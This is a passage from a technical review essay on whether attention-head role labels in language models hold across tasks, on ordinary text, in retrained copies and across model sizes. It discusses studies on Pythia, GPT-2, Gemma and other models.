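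The selected heads did well on the first three. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, including a control family of factual questions, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal mainly hurt the intended family. A classifier identified the family from the outputs of such sets with 76 to 93% accuracy. Restoring outputs at the prompt's positions often repaired nearly all the damage, which suggests the model depends on those heads while it processes the question. Other heads mattered only while it produced the answer.

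The last column of the table shows the change in log-probability of the answer that the moved computation would give. A successful transfer should raise this log-probability much more than the controls do and change which answer the model ranks first.

| Model and family | Layer and head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209 |
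| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

The effect in the first row is smaller than in its control. Moving the head's output from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the equivalent figure was 1.338. The head therefore seems to carry general information about the source prompt rather than anything specific to the operation. This makes sense for a head in the first layer, which has access only to the prompt's tokens and their positions.

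None of the heads Quirke tested in this way transferred a computation cleanly. But the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation family, and most results for individual heads lack confidence intervals.

The positive controls leave a larger gap in the evidence. In Qwen, Quirke added a function vector, which summarises a task in the way Todd and colleagues describe, to prompts that didn't specify the task, and success rose from 26.7% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, as prompts in the head tests do.

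Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. Only one developed a compact internal signal for the operation, and it was in the residual stream rather than in a single head's output. Changing that signal made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. Quirke has no example in which moving a head's output overrides an explicit instruction, so we can't tell how often the test would detect a head that carries the computation.

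Quirke's last experiment used longer calculations such as $(a+b)\times c$ in Qwen. A classifier could easily identify the inner operation from the residual stream, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. That makes a large effect unlikely for this direction and layer. The matching experiment in Llama failed its setup checks, so it provides no evidence for or against an effect.

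### The same heads under a different instruction

These failures may occur because the model spreads the instruction over many components. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, found evidence for this in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B. Their prompts state whether each of three links between points is present, then ask about one of them. Without changing the prompt, they added a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token of the instruction and every token after it. Both models then answered as if the prompt had asked about another link, on all 512 prompts where the two links had different answers.

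Mohapatra and Bassett measured how much two later heads responded to changes in each fact. After the edit, the share of the response due to the newly requested fact rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma, and by 69 and 92 in Qwen. But restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. The edit can therefore override the instruction, but its effect on the answer depends little on either head. This fits Quirke's results, although the models and tasks differ.

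Here too, whether the heads changed roles depends on the label. The label "responds to fact 1" stops being true after the edit, but "carries the requested fact" could remain true throughout.

A head's effect on later heads can also change with the task, which matters for labels like "S-inhibition". Mohapatra and Bassett predicted one head's response to another using either a model fitted to the current task or an average over two tasks. The task-specific model's prediction error was 54% lower in Gemma but only 5% lower in Qwen.

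### Text-copying heads on tasks without text

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, tested a much larger change of task by taking six layers from Gemma 4 31B, keeping their weights fixed, and training a small interface so that the layers could process bit strings. The four tasks were copying, recalling paired items, adding binary numbers, and predicting a simple cellular automaton, in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours.

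Bektursun looked for text-copying heads by scoring how much each head attends to tokens that match the current one in 95 English sentences. This is closer to a test for duplicate-token heads, since it doesn't measure whether the head copies anything. Bektursun then removed each of the 192 heads in turn on the bit-string tasks. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one task, and four of them were among the 38 with the highest text-copying scores. If five heads were picked at random, the chance of at least four being among those 38 would be 0.6%.

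One of the four, head 28 in layer 26, also mattered on a simulated cube-moving robot task. Removing it lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while removing a control head from the same layer lowered it to 46.7%. The control was weak, however, because removing it lowered the success rate by only 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for an average head in that layer. Over five training runs, removing the text-copying head did on average 1.8 times as much damage as removing the control. In a separate comparison with a head that had similarly large output weights, removing it did only 1.2 times as much. Within layer 26, heads with higher text-copying scores tended to matter less.

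These results suggest that the new tasks use some of the same heads, but there is little evidence that the heads do the same thing. When Bektursun moved a head's output from one bit string to another, the model reproduced the first string's answer no more often than chance. Keeping only the four heads and removing the other 188 also left performance at about chance. Bektursun claims only that the heads are important in both settings and leaves open whether they use the same mechanism.

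## Do roles found on test prompts hold on ordinary text?

Researchers assign most role labels using prompts designed to bring out one behaviour, such as repeated random tokens or sentences with two names. Such prompts make up a tiny fraction of the text a model processes. A label like "induction head" sounds like a general description of the head, but it can be correct on the test prompts and still cover only a small part of what the head does. The test can also miss heads that do a looser version of the same job on ordinary text.

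### How heads divide their attention in novels

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined where attention goes in long prose by running Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each of the model's 1,024 heads, Oskin sorted the attention into twelve categories by target, such as the previous token, the tokens two to eight places back, or an induction target. Oskin excluded attention sinks, which received about 60% of all attention.

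The median head gave only 23% of its remaining attention to its top category. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Across all heads, induction targets received 3.4% of the remaining attention.

These figures probably overstate how many roles each head has. Several of the categories are distances, so a head that always attended to the subject of the sentence would count as diffuse, because the subject might be three tokens back in one sentence and twenty in another. When Oskin merged the twelve categories into four, 191 heads were nearly pure, and all of them attended to nearby tokens.

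The copying role does exist on ordinary text, even though copying takes up little of the model's attention. Oskin picked 16 heads that read from earlier occurrences of the current token and tested a rule that predicts whatever followed the occurrence these heads attend to. This rule improved a basic forecast of the model's next token more than any rule that ignored attention. Repeating the selection on the other half of the novels gave 13 of the same 16 heads.

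### Induction outside the random-token test

In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic present an interactive tool for studying heads on a broad sample of text. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and also published a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B. A researcher picks a head with an extreme score on some measure, browses the passages where it attends most strongly, and looks for the features that explain a particular case. A feature is a recurring direction in the model's activations, such as one that is active on a certain sound at the end of a line. The tool splits the attention score between two tokens into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token, and breaks down the head's output in a similar way.

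One of the measures is the induction score, computed on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one of the looser heads attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The pair of features that contributes most to this attention is an "ea" sound at the end of a line on the query side and a line break after an "ee" sound on the key side. As in literal induction, the head promotes the token it attends to, here a line break. Other heads match words with their translations or antonyms, or "aunt" with "uncle".

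Whether these heads count as induction heads depends on how closely the two tokens have to match. A score that counts only identical tokens misses looser matches, so it understates how much induction the later heads do on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues give examples rather than counts, so the size of this error is unknown.

The random-token test can also hide differences between heads that match exact tokens. When a random sequence repeats, almost every token in the second copy has a long run of matching tokens before it, so a head that needs a long match passes as easily as one that needs only a single matching token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports one head of each kind in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. With a single matching token, head 5.1 had an induction score below 0.3 and head 5.5 about 0.7. With longer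 matches, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7.

They then took real passages in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one of them so that only one still matched. The average induction score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Both heads qualify as induction heads on random tokens, but head 5.1 does almost no induction on text where only single tokens recur.

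Duplicate-token heads keep their role better on ordinary text, at least in where they attend. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, wrote 100 sets of sentences that repeated a word, used a synonym or did neither. Four heads in GPT-2 small attended from a repeated word to its earlier copy at least 51 times as strongly as from a new word to a random earlier position. On 761 Wikipedia passages, the ratios were still between 15 and 54, and the heads missed fewer than 1% of repeats.

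After a further control, Balogh withdrew the label from one of the four heads, 3.0, which is also a duplicate-token head in the IOI circuit. Balogh varied the number of different tokens in 200-token texts and checked whether the heads also responded to tokens that had not appeared before. Head 3.0 responded to all of them, as unrelated heads did. Head 1.11 responded to 97% of them once the text contained 20 different tokens, but Balogh kept its label because the rate rose with the number of different tokens. Most ordinary passages contain more than 20 different tokens, so this control would hardly distinguish the two heads on ordinary text. Ablation also showed that the heads contribute to predictions for both new and repeated tokens, so detecting repeats is only part of what they do.

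### Heads with several jobs

The clearest case in *HeadVis* is an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that it helps track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad sample of text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Together, the three behaviours account for most of the examples they examined.

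The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests they are different jobs. Luger and colleagues treat this clustering only as a hint, because activations can differ in ways that don't affect attention. Even a correct list of jobs can leave out important details. When they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the features had revealed.

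Stronger causal evidence comes from a four-layer model without MLP layers. Researchers had noticed its head 1.4 acting as a rough previous-token head in one part of a prompt and as an induction head in another. They collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention weights, one for each position in 5,000 samples of web text and code, and classified a row only if a known behaviour explained at least 95% of it. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. Many rows fitted none of the categories, including about 87% of those at certain line breaks.

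The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour should matter, they forced the head to attend only to the first token.

| Behaviour | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Matching an indented line to a more deeply indented one | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 100% | 80% |

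Doing the same at other positions had little effect. The head therefore matters for all three behaviours, but a researcher who used only one set of prompts would have given it one label.

To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer, with the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has a separate section $d_{i,k}$ for every head $k$, and the length of that section indicates how much of the feature the head writes:

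$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest $h_{i,k}$ and judged whether they were closely related. The researcher judged that they were in only 14 heads. The other 130 are the basis for the paper's estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features may not include a head's rarer jobs, so some of the 14 could have more than one. The estimate also depends on how broadly the inspector defines a job. All ten features for head 5.10 track the topic of the text and promote words related to it. The survey counted this as several jobs because the topics were unrelated, but promoting words that fit the topic could also be a single job. Kissane and colleagues checked one head, 10.2, without using the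 autoencoder. Ablating it damaged both digit copying and web address completion, two tasks with little in common, more than ablating any other head in layer 10 did.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write in many directions, while a single neuron can write in only one. A head with several jobs can therefore use a different direction for each, so that later components can distinguish them. In principle, researchers could then split the head into several heads with one job each and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't carried it out.

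### Labels that are too narrow or too tidy

A head that behaves unexpectedly on ordinary text may still have a single function that its original label described too narrowly. Earlier research identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it attends most strongly contain such questions. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, it copies whatever content is relevant to what the model is about to write, such as a sentiment label or the name of the next speaker in a dialogue.

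Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad job. Different features are involved in each case, so the head could have separate jobs that follow the same pattern. But its key weights map several of these features to nearly the same place, even though the features are almost unrelated in the residual stream. For the head that connects the parts of years, the features closest to a year feature are all about years. Luger and colleagues aren't fully convinced that the answer-selection head has one job, because they have checked only a few examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it on the rest.

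Another head's role is very clear on test prompts but hard to recognise elsewhere. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five listed cities were in one country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country most strongly to the foreign city. This happens because, under the head's weights, a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is unrelated to the keys of other cities (+0.01).

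On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples don't clearly fit this rule, and some don't involve places at all. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was still responding to a mismatch between places. A classifier that looks only at which tokens a head connects could not detect this. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places, so the 98% result supports a claim about the head's behavior on the sentences they wrote, but does not yet justify a general label for the head.

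### Different circuits with the same mechanism

In the cases so far, a head with a single label can do several jobs, or a broader job than the label describes. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer separate mechanisms from circuits that only look different. This matters for ordinary text because its words range from very common to very rare, and the model might use a different circuit for rare words than for common ones.

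*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model has to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in Pythia's training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixes the bands and samples words according to their frequency. All words are lowercase and have matched lengths across bands.

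ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, starts with all the connections between heads and MLP blocks. It goes through them one at a time, replacing the signal on each connection with its value from a prompt without the repetition, and deletes the connection if the model's output barely changes. The researchers ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

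In the table, overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition, fresh sample | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | 42% | 92% | 96% | 93% | 88% |
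| Accuracy on the other conditions | 39% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy with only the connections found in all five conditions | 30% | 62% | 51% | 42% | 12% |

In the 1.4B model, circuits from different conditions share little more than a third of their connections. Two circuits for the same condition differ almost as much, so most of the variation comes from the search. The circuits also work nearly as well on the other conditions as on their own. A researcher with only one circuit for rare words and one for common words could easily mistake this variation for a difference in how the model handles them.

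The connections found in only one condition don't seem to be specialised either. When they were added to the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose by 81 to 97% as much as accuracy on the condition they came from. The connections common to all five aren't sufficient by themselves, as the last row shows. Adding those found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model above 70M. The paper's claim that a shared core recovers at least 99% of performance refers to this larger set.

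Transfer was sometimes less even. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for common words being smaller. When they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, circuits again transferred well. But the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so it doesn't look like a general property of rare words.

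In another test, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the models above 70M, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and replacements from the same band worked no better. This is limited evidence for a shared mechanism, because the replacement worked best in the last few layers, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. It shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but they could still have computed it differently.

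The best reason to trust the negative result is that the method can find two mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy the answer from the prompt, or look it up in a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and lookup on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for fresh samples of the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method might still miss a subtler separation in a pretrained model.

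The study varies only word frequency and keeps the artificial layout, so it doesn't show that the copying circuit works the same way in ordinary text. It also compares connections, which vary more than the heads themselves. In the 1.4B model, keeping every outgoing connection from the components in the strict core raised accuracy from 12% to 97%. This core includes all 25 of the model's heads that attend to the correct answer in the usual induction pattern. These heads keep their role for both rare and common words.

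### How stable the labels are

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows how much role labels vary when nothing important has changed. The researchers labelled each head by its average attention from the final position, using thresholds of 0.20 for attention to the previous token, 0.30 for the first token and 0.15 for induction. A head that passed more than one threshold got the label for which its score was highest relative to the threshold.

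The label "induction" is especially sensitive to the definition. By the paper's reported percentages, about 27 of the 1,088 heads in the five models fit its main definition, which is closer to that of a duplicate-token head, while 100 show the canonical induction pattern. The 86.9% agreement between the two definitions comes mainly from heads that are sinks or have no clear pattern under either, so it is a poor measure of whether two classifiers find the same induction heads.

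The 77 to 87% agreement between fresh samples of prompts is a baseline for comparisons with ordinary text. If a fifth of the head labels changed between test prompts and news articles, a new sample of test prompts might have changed just as many.

Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35% of the labels, but conclusions about groups of heads were more stable. Sinks were under-represented in the strict core in all 25 combinations of model and threshold tested. Previous-token heads were over-represented in all 25, although the result was statistically significant in only 20. Labels like these can support claims about what kinds of heads a circuit contains, even when individual labels are unreliable.

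## Do retrained copies of a model contain the same heads?

The tests so far kept the model fixed and changed the task or the text. The smallest change to the model is to retrain it with the same architecture and data but a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. If a role classifier fails on such a copy, the cause can't be a difference in size or architecture. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training, points out that we usually don't know whether a circuit found in GPT-2 small also exists in a copy trained with another seed.

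The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so corresponding heads in two copies will have the same number only by chance. We therefore ask whether each head in one copy has a counterpart somewhere in the other.

### Matching attention patterns across 1,210 models

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of GPT-like models. Twenty-four are small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of these have no MLP layers. The researchers trained each small configuration 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two are versions of GPT-2 small, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

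To find a head's counterpart in another copy, they ran both copies on the same 100 short prompts and compared attention patterns. The stability of head $h$ in copy $m$ is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\left(A^{m}_h(p),\,A^{n}_j(p)\right)$$

Here $A^m_h(p)$ is the head's matrix of attention weights on prompt $p$, flattened into a vector, and $N$ is the number of copies. For each other copy $n$, the formula finds the head $j$ in the same layer whose attention is most similar on average, then averages these highest similarities over all the copies. A head with an exact match in every copy scores 1.

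In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The other deep models showed a similar dip, with the least stable layer 40 to 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models.

When Bali and colleagues let each head match a head in any layer of the other copy, the scores rose only slightly, so heads moving to another layer don't explain the dip. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, although heads in the middle layers often matched heads in neighbouring ones.

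Bali and colleagues suggest that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate, but the evidence is weak. They removed each head in turn, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated the damage with the head's stability. In deeper layers, removing less stable heads tended to do more damage. The correlations are small and noisy, though, and in many models each is computed from only eight heads.

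### Whether a low match means a different role

A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 30% of the heads have changed roles. Suppose an induction head in one copy puts all its attention on the induction target, while its counterpart in another copy puts 40% there and 60% on the first token. Both read the same information, but the cosine similarity between their attention patterns at those positions is only about 0.55.

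Comparing attention patterns can just as easily make different heads look the same. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first token. One puts the remaining 10% on the induction target, and the other puts it on the previous token. Their similarity is 0.99, even though any useful work they do is different. The measure also ignores what the heads output.

The score also doesn't show how many heads have a given role. If one copy has four induction heads and another has one, all four can match that one head.

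The dip could come partly from how much heads resemble others in the same layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads differ most from each other in the middle layers, while early and late layers contain many similar heads. In a layer where most heads look alike, any head will have a close match in another copy, even without a specific counterpart. To correct for this, we would need to subtract the similarity expected between unrelated heads.

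A stability score also means little without the prompt length. When Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words, stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to the larger number of relationships between tokens, but the measure itself accounts for part of the fall. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the table is the same for every head. If two heads both attend to a single token in each row, but never to the same one after the first row, their similarity is still 0.20 on five tokens, compared with 0.02 on fifty.

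The choice of optimiser also affects stability. Half of the configurations used Adam and the other half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every training step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP layers, and barely changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, the layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.96 to almost zero.

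If that is right, a developer could make circuits easier to transfer with almost no drawback. But smaller query weights can also spread a head's attention more evenly, and two evenly spread patterns are similar whatever the heads do. Comparing the gain in stability with any rise in similarity between unrelated heads would help distinguish the two explanations.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They compared residual streams with centred kernel alignment, which measures how far prompts with similar vectors in one copy also have similar vectors in the other. Rotating the vectors doesn't change its scores, and those scores aren't on the same scale as similarities between attention patterns, so the size of the gap means little. The result is still plausible, because Maiorca and colleagues found a similar contrast between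 different models. The models were very similar in how much attention each token receives, but much less similar in how that attention is distributed across depth.

The direct test would be to apply existing role classifiers to these copies and ablate the heads the classifiers identify. Bali and colleagues have published the weights of all their models, so other researchers could do this without training anything.

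### Six copies that learned to retrieve a code

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* comes closer to testing what heads do. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads six times on simple children's stories. A tenth of the training examples gave a codeword in a sentence such as "The secret code is...", followed by filler and a question asking for the code. All six copies learned to answer the question.

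In each copy, Xu picked four to six heads whose output became much more varied during training, as measured by the participation ratio. In the copy with seed 42, all four selected heads were in the first of the eight layers. In the other five copies, they were all in the last three.

Removing the four heads in copy 42 lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect. Removing only the most important of the four left accuracy at 59.6%, so the heads partly compensate for one another. Each of the four put 14 to 27% of its attention on the codeword when the model had to produce it, 42 to 95 times as much as on an average other position.

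Xu then removed each copy's selected heads from every other copy and presented the results as a grid, with the sets of heads as rows and the copies as columns. According to the caption, accuracy collapses on the diagonal, where a copy loses its own selected heads, and doesn't change anywhere else. This would be good evidence that the selected heads matter in their own copy, but not that the copies work differently. Six copies that differed only in the order of their heads could produce the same grid, because the same number would refer to unrelated heads in different copies.

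The detailed results for two of the copies also contradict the caption.

| Heads removed | Accuracy of copy 42 | Accuracy of copy 271 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four selected in copy 42 (first layer) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four selected in copy 271 (last two layers) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Other heads from the first layer | 84.7% | not reported |

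In copy 271, removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as those selected in copy 42 did slightly more damage than removing the heads Xu had selected for copy 271. Xu concludes that both copies use these four heads and that copy 271 also uses heads in later layers.

That would be a remarkable coincidence, since head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 heads in a layer. More likely, copy 271 depends on many of its first-layer heads, so removing almost any four would do similar damage. The table lacks the control that would test this.

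The selection method may also have missed important heads in copy 271. In copy 42, the participation ratio of the four selected heads changed by 20 to 23, while no other head's ratio changed by more than 12. In copy 271, the ratio of the selected heads changed by only 9 to 11, and Xu reports that no first-layer head's ratio changed by more than 11. Some first-layer heads may therefore have changed as much as the selected ones.

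The best evidence of a real difference between the copies is that copy 42 hardly uses its last two layers for this task. Removing all 32 heads in those layers lowered its accuracy only to 82.6%, while removing four heads from the same layers of copy 271 halved that copy's accuracy. The copies couldn't differ in this way if their heads were only shuffled within layers.

The two copies may also find the code in different ways. A first-layer head has access only to the tokens and their positions, but it could recognise a codeword because codewords come from a fixed list of 512. A head in a later layer could instead use information from earlier heads about which word followed "The secret code is". Xu measured attention to the codeword only for first-layer heads in copy 42, so we don't know whether the late heads in the other copies do this.

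Xu suggests that the wider circuit in copy 271 generalises better, but the evidence is weak. Copy 271 scored 66% on a harder test with longer gaps and distracting words, compared with 33% for copy 42. But copy 42's own score on that test fell from 93.9% to 22.1% between two points in training, a larger difference than the one between the two copies.

### When heads form and where

The two copies show why "the same head" needs a more precise definition. Trott modelled his five kinds of correspondence on the ways neuroscientists compare cells in different brains. He argues that induction heads in different models already correspond in four of these ways: function, position, timing and relations to other heads. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, an essay about the paper, he says he knows of no study that tests whether induction heads correspond in the fifth way, location in weight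 space.

To try out the idea, Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine copies each of four Pythia models, which range from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points during training, he measured each head's average attention to the previous token in ten English stories. He therefore applied the same role classifier unchanged to 36 models, though it uses only attention and no ablation.

Such heads formed at nearly the same point in training in all the copies. In all four sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The curves of two copies of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will be strongly correlated. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence, although the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are too far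 apart to reveal small differences in timing.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also supports the result on timing. It trained three copies of a model with each of six combinations of batch size and context length. Within each combination, induction heads appeared after nearly the same number of training steps. When they appear therefore seems to depend mainly on the training settings and very little on the seed.

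The copies agreed less on where the heads form. In the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. A researcher who found the head in one copy and searched only that layer in another could easily miss it. The results on position also changed when Trott scored heads by dividing their attention to the previous token by their attention to the current token, while the results on timing stayed the same.

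Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found almost the same pattern for heads that help interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows the lamb is food. In all nine copies of the smallest Pythia model, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head where it was strongest was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest.

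This may not be independent evidence, because the two studies used the same nine copies and may well have found many of the same heads. In the sentences Rivière and Trott used, the helpful word always came just before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would score highly. They report that the heads in this model were very sensitive to the helpful word's position.

A difference of one layer is also small compared with that between Xu's copies, where the selected heads were at opposite ends of the model. Previous-token heads are useful for almost any text, and induction heads in later layers depend on their output, which probably limits where previous-token heads can form. Xu's code task may have several good solutions at different depths. If so, roles that serve narrow tasks should vary more between copies than basic roles do, but nobody has compared the two in the same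 set of copies.

### How many neurons recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had asked the same question about neurons two years earlier. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, they compared five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. They recorded every MLP neuron's activation on 100 million tokens and looked for the neuron in each of the other copies whose activation correlated most strongly with it.

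Unlike Bali and colleagues, they subtracted a baseline. For neuron $i$, they calculated

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of other copies and $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$. The baseline $\bar\rho^m_{ij}$ is the same correlation after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of copy $m$. It shows how good a match would be if the layer carried the same information but its individual neurons had no special meaning.

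Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a cutoff they acknowledge has no theoretical basis. By this standard, about 1.3% of neurons are universal in GPT-2 medium, 1.3% in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The universal neurons usually have a clear meaning, such as responding to one word, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later reported that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them stay universal from one stage to the next, and that removing them makes predictions significantly worse.

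These percentages don't show that heads are more stable than neurons. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and Bali and colleagues didn't subtract it. A corrected score for heads could be much lower than 0.70.

The copies had much more in common when Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons by their output weights instead of matching individual neurons across copies. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that promote a related set of tokens, such as years, became more common from about halfway through the model. In the last layers, neurons that suppress such a set outnumbered them. A classifier for these two kinds of neuron would therefore find similar numbers at similar depths in every copy, even though most individual neurons have no close counterpart.

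## Do roles carry over to larger models?

Unlike a retrained copy, a larger model usually has more heads and layers, so it could spread a role over several heads, put it at a different depth, or replace it with a better method. The cleanest comparisons stay within one family, so that size changes but the training data doesn't. Most of them use Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same data for 300 billion tokens and released 154 checkpoints of each model.

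### When each kind of head appears

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia models on four simple tasks. One was IOI. The others were completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. The study measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

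The study found each circuit with an automated method that uses gradients to estimate how much every connection matters. It then kept the smallest set of connections that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance. MLP layers do most of the computation in the circuits for verbs and pronouns, so the evidence about head roles comes from the other two tasks.

Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in each circuit with tests from earlier studies. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Successor heads appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already occurred. The models learned to pick a later year just after the induction heads appeared, and learned IOI as the name-mover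 heads appeared or shortly afterwards.

Larger models didn't always learn IOI faster. Models with 410M to 2.8B parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the same rate as the 160M model.

These results are better evidence of when heads take on their roles during training than of how strongly they perform them. Tigges and colleagues scaled each model's scores relative to its own scores at other checkpoints, so the curves can't show whether a large model has more or stronger name-movers than a small one.

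### Different heads in the same circuit

The heads that fill a role can change during training. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. Role labels from one checkpoint can therefore be wrong at a later one, even when performance hasn't changed.

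Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm also stayed the same, but only for IOI. They first worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia 160M and divided it into three steps. For each step they used path patching to calculate

$$r=\frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected roles}}{\text{effect of all heads that could contribute}}$$

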